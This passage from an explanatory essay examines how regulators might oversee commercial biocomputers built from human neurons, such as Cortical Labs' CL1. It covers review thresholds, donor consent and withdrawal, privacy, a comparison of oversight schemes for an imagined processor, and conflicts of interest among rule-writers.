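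Under the council's list, a processor in a closed loop could need extra scrutiny no matter how simple its tissue was. Some features on these lists, such as oscillations, are weak evidence of consciousness. But a feature that triggers a review doesn't have to be as reliable as a test for consciousness, because a false alarm leads to a review, not a ban.

Companies could still avoid review, even by accident, if its trigger were badly designed. Suppose review became compulsory at five million neurons. A CL1 with 800,000 would fall below that, but the 15 linked units in a HIVE would contain 12 million. A rule that counted only the neurons in each unit would miss the HIVE. Regulators could instead count neurons across linked units, but they would need to define "linked". Sharing a power supply shouldn't count, but exchanging signals many times a second perhaps should.

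The word "organoid" causes a similar problem. The Nuffield Council's recommendations cover "neural organoids and similar models", which it explains mainly in terms of three-dimensional tissue. The Council discusses the CL1 as an example of biocomputing, but it isn't clear whether the flat culture inside would count as a similar model. If not, the guidance would cover FinalSpark's organoids but not Cortical Labs' neurons, although both companies connect living tissue to software. Ishida and colleagues argue that flat cultures and organoids differ only by degree. A trigger for oversight based on what the tissue can do would avoid the problem.

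### What donors agree to

People who donate cells for stem-cell research usually give generic consent, which covers a wide range of unspecified future uses. Biobanks prefer this because a stem-cell line can last indefinitely and nobody can list all its uses in advance. In principle, a line from one blood sample could supply 1,000 CL1 processors. Their neurons live for six months at most, so running them for five years would take at least 10,000 cultures. Someone who gave blood for medical research years ago might never learn that neurons with their genes were being used in a data centre.

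Some donors would object to the use of their cells in this research. The Asilomar participants expected religious or moral objections to creating "artificial life" or "human-machine hybrids", as well as concern for the dignity of human neural tissue. In an American study that the Nuffield Council cites, some participants saw organoids as an extension of the donor. Other donors may worry that an organoid would keep their memories. Ishida and colleagues reply that organoids are far too simple to reproduce anyone's mind or personality.

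Donors who understand that the tissue can't contain their memories may still object to some uses of it. A donor may be glad to help patients with Alzheimer's disease but not want to help a company sell fraud detection.

Biobanks could give donors more control than they have under generic consent. With specific consent, donors agree only to a named purpose. With tiered consent, donors choose among kinds of use on the form, so they could allow medical research but not computing. With dynamic consent, the biobank keeps in touch with donors so they can update their choices when new uses arise. China's guidelines favour dynamic consent and let donors opt in again when research takes an unexpected direction.

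People disagree about how much control they want. In a British public dialogue in 2017, some participants thought the limits in tiered and dynamic consent could put them off taking part. Most participants in a similar exercise across several European countries wanted some restrictions on broad consent. In a Japanese survey that Ishida and colleagues cite, many people opposed broad consent for brain organoid research. Dynamic consent is also expensive to administer, and some donors don't want anyone to contact them again.

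The Asilomar participants didn't agree on a consent model. The Nuffield Council recommends that consent forms mention realistically foreseeable uses of organoids. Computing is now one of them, since two companies already sell it. For new donors, a separate question about commercial computing would add one line to the form and avoid most of the cost of dynamic consent, so it is hard to see a good reason to leave it out.

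Existing cell lines are more difficult because information about the original donor isn't always available, and tracing people can be slow and expensive. If a consent form mentions only medical research, a bank could instead decide that it doesn't cover commercial computing and refuse to supply the line for that use. This would probably disappoint some donors who wouldn't have minded, but it wouldn't commit anyone to a use they never considered.

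Donors can also withdraw in theory, but this may be impossible in practice once a laboratory has made a cell line from their tissue. Suppose a donor withdrew after a company had shipped 1,000 processors. The bank could destroy the vials in its freezer, but the neurons already in use could be removed only if the company knew which units contained them and could recall those units. Ishida and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the right to withdraw should extend to organoids. At the least, donors should know before they sign that they may be unable to withdraw after a certain point.

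The way a company sells its neurons also affects donors' privacy. The cells carry the donor's genes, so nobody can make them completely anonymous. A customer who rents remote access receives only recordings of electrical activity, but one who buys a processor has the living cells and could sequence their DNA, which might reveal the donor's risk of neurological disease. A sales contract could forbid this, though the seller might struggle to enforce it.

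Donors don't usually share in profits made from their cells. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), California's highest court rejected a patient's claim to own cells that researchers had used to develop a commercial cell line. The family of Henrietta Lacks has had more success by arguing that companies unjustly enriched themselves with cells taken without her consent. One company settled, and in 2024 a federal court refused to dismiss a case against another. A donor who knowingly signed away any share of future profits would probably have a weaker claim.

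### One imagined processor under each scheme

Suppose a company grows assembloids with a cortex, a midbrain and two million neurons. The tissue has a daily sleep-wake cycle and receives feedback from a simulated world. The company made it from blood that someone donated in 2018 for medical research. The company has no university partner, and it rents 1,000 units to banks for fraud detection. The table shows what would probably happen under the existing guidelines and each proposal.

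| Scheme | What the company would have to do | Who would judge the product | Could anyone stop the rentals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International stem-cell guidelines | Report the work, if it chose to follow them | Nobody, while the tissue stayed in a dish | No |
| China's guidelines, if they applied to a commercial product | Monitor the tissue's activity and go back to the donor | A specialised ethics committee | Perhaps, by refusing approval |
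| National Academies, 2021 | Nothing new | Nobody, until someone revisited the question | No |
| Embedded ethics | Work with ethicists from the design stage | The ethicists would advise and the company would decide | No |
| Asia Pacific Working Group | Show that fraud detection justified using this tissue | An ethics committee | Only if regulators adopted the recommendations |
| Nuffield Council | Log the project and accept closer ethical scrutiny | Reviewers using the planned guidance | Not without a new law |
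| Asilomar | Undergo a full review if the tissue crossed a threshold | Probably a local committee with international advice | Not settled |

The Asia Pacific group's proposals would be the hardest for this company to satisfy. A working midbrain would make the tissue a sentience candidate under Birch's account, so the company would have to justify using it, which would be difficult because ordinary chips can already detect fraud.

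The company could avoid much of this by replacing the assembloid with a flat layer of neurons. There would then be little reason to call the tissue a sentience candidate, and it might not count as an organoid. The problem with the donor's consent would remain.

Most of these schemes also lack a way to make a private company cooperate. The Asilomar participants suggested that funders could attach conditions to grants, journals could require proof of ethical review, and professional societies could make compliance a condition of membership. A company funded by rental income can operate without grants, journal publications or society memberships, but it still needs a supply of cells.

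Tissue banks may therefore have more influence over such a company than journals do. The Nuffield Council recommends that British banks refuse requests from overseas if the intended use would break British law or fall short of accepted ethical standards. If banks applied the same policy to domestic requests, it could affect a computing company immediately, without an act of Parliament. The company could still recruit its own donors, but it would have to tell them what it planned to do.

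### Whether rules would come too early

The Nuffield Council argues that current organoids are models of brain tissue, not brains, and that nobody has shown they need legal protection. Legislation is also slow to write and hard to change, so a law about today's organoids might not suit the tissue grown in 2035. But if governments wait for a scandal, they may pass a hasty law that stops useful research. The council therefore wants the British government to work out its options now and legislate only if the evidence changes.

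This is a good argument against giving organoids legal protection now, since nobody could say what a company would have to measure, but a weak one against keeping records or improving consent. Donors have an interest in knowing that companies already sell human neurons, whether or not those neurons can feel anything.

Another objection is that regulators would be reacting to headlines. The Nuffield Council cites a 2022 analysis of news about organoids, which found that most articles were neutral but the rest tended towards alarm or exaggerated promises of cures. Ishida and colleagues warn that fear of imminent consciousness, or of copying a donor's mind, distracts people from more realistic problems. But they say scientists shouldn't dismiss such fears, because the fears may reflect a lack of trust.

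The Asilomar participants blamed hype about the field on researchers and university press offices as well as journalists, and cited claims to have created sentience in organoids as an example of harmful exaggeration. They suggested that journals check press releases for accuracy. Measurable triggers for review would also help, because a company couldn't avoid review by playing down its product, and a laboratory wouldn't face review just because a newspaper called its tissue a brain.

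A more serious concern is that oversight could hinder medical research. Ishida and colleagues warn against prohibiting harmless work, and an Asilomar working group thought an oversight system would fail if it became "too bureaucratic, onerous, or too broad". The burden depends on what a rule requires. Adding a project to an institution's log might take an hour, while a full review could delay an experiment by months. Regulators could keep the burden low by requiring only a log entry for simple tissue and reserving full reviews for tissue that meets a trigger.

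Regulating computing while exempting medicine wouldn't work if regulators defined computing by the machine, because a scientist could use the same CL1 to test an epilepsy drug one week and to play a game the next. A rule based on the purpose of an experiment would separate the two, but someone would have to check what customers were doing.

### When developers help write the rules

Brett Kagan, a joint first author on the Asia Pacific group's paper, works for Cortical Labs and owns shares in it. The group disclosed this in the paper and explained that it didn't consider integrating organoids with computers at length because it wanted to establish general principles first. Cortical Labs was also among the institutions behind the organoid intelligence plan, so it helped propose embedded ethics.

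There is no evidence that Kagan weakened the recommendations, and most of his co-authors were academics. But the group dropped any recommendation to which a member maintained a reasoned objection. This gave every author something close to a veto, including Kagan, whose employer would have to follow any strict rule about commercial processors. It also helps explain why the recommendations are so general.

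Leaving companies out of discussions about biocomputing excludes the people who know most about how these machines work. The list of Asilomar attendees includes nobody from Cortical Labs or FinalSpark, and the report recommends involving industry in the next stage. Academic scientists also have interests to protect. The Nuffield Council's working group included Madeline Lancaster, who pioneered cerebral organoids, and a strict law could limit her research as well as a company's sales.

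Developers could supply data and comment on drafts without voting on the thresholds that trigger a review. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark know how many neurons their devices contain, how long the tissue lives and how customers stimulate it, and a committee can't set sensible thresholds without that information. But the people who set them shouldn't have their income or their own experiments at stake.
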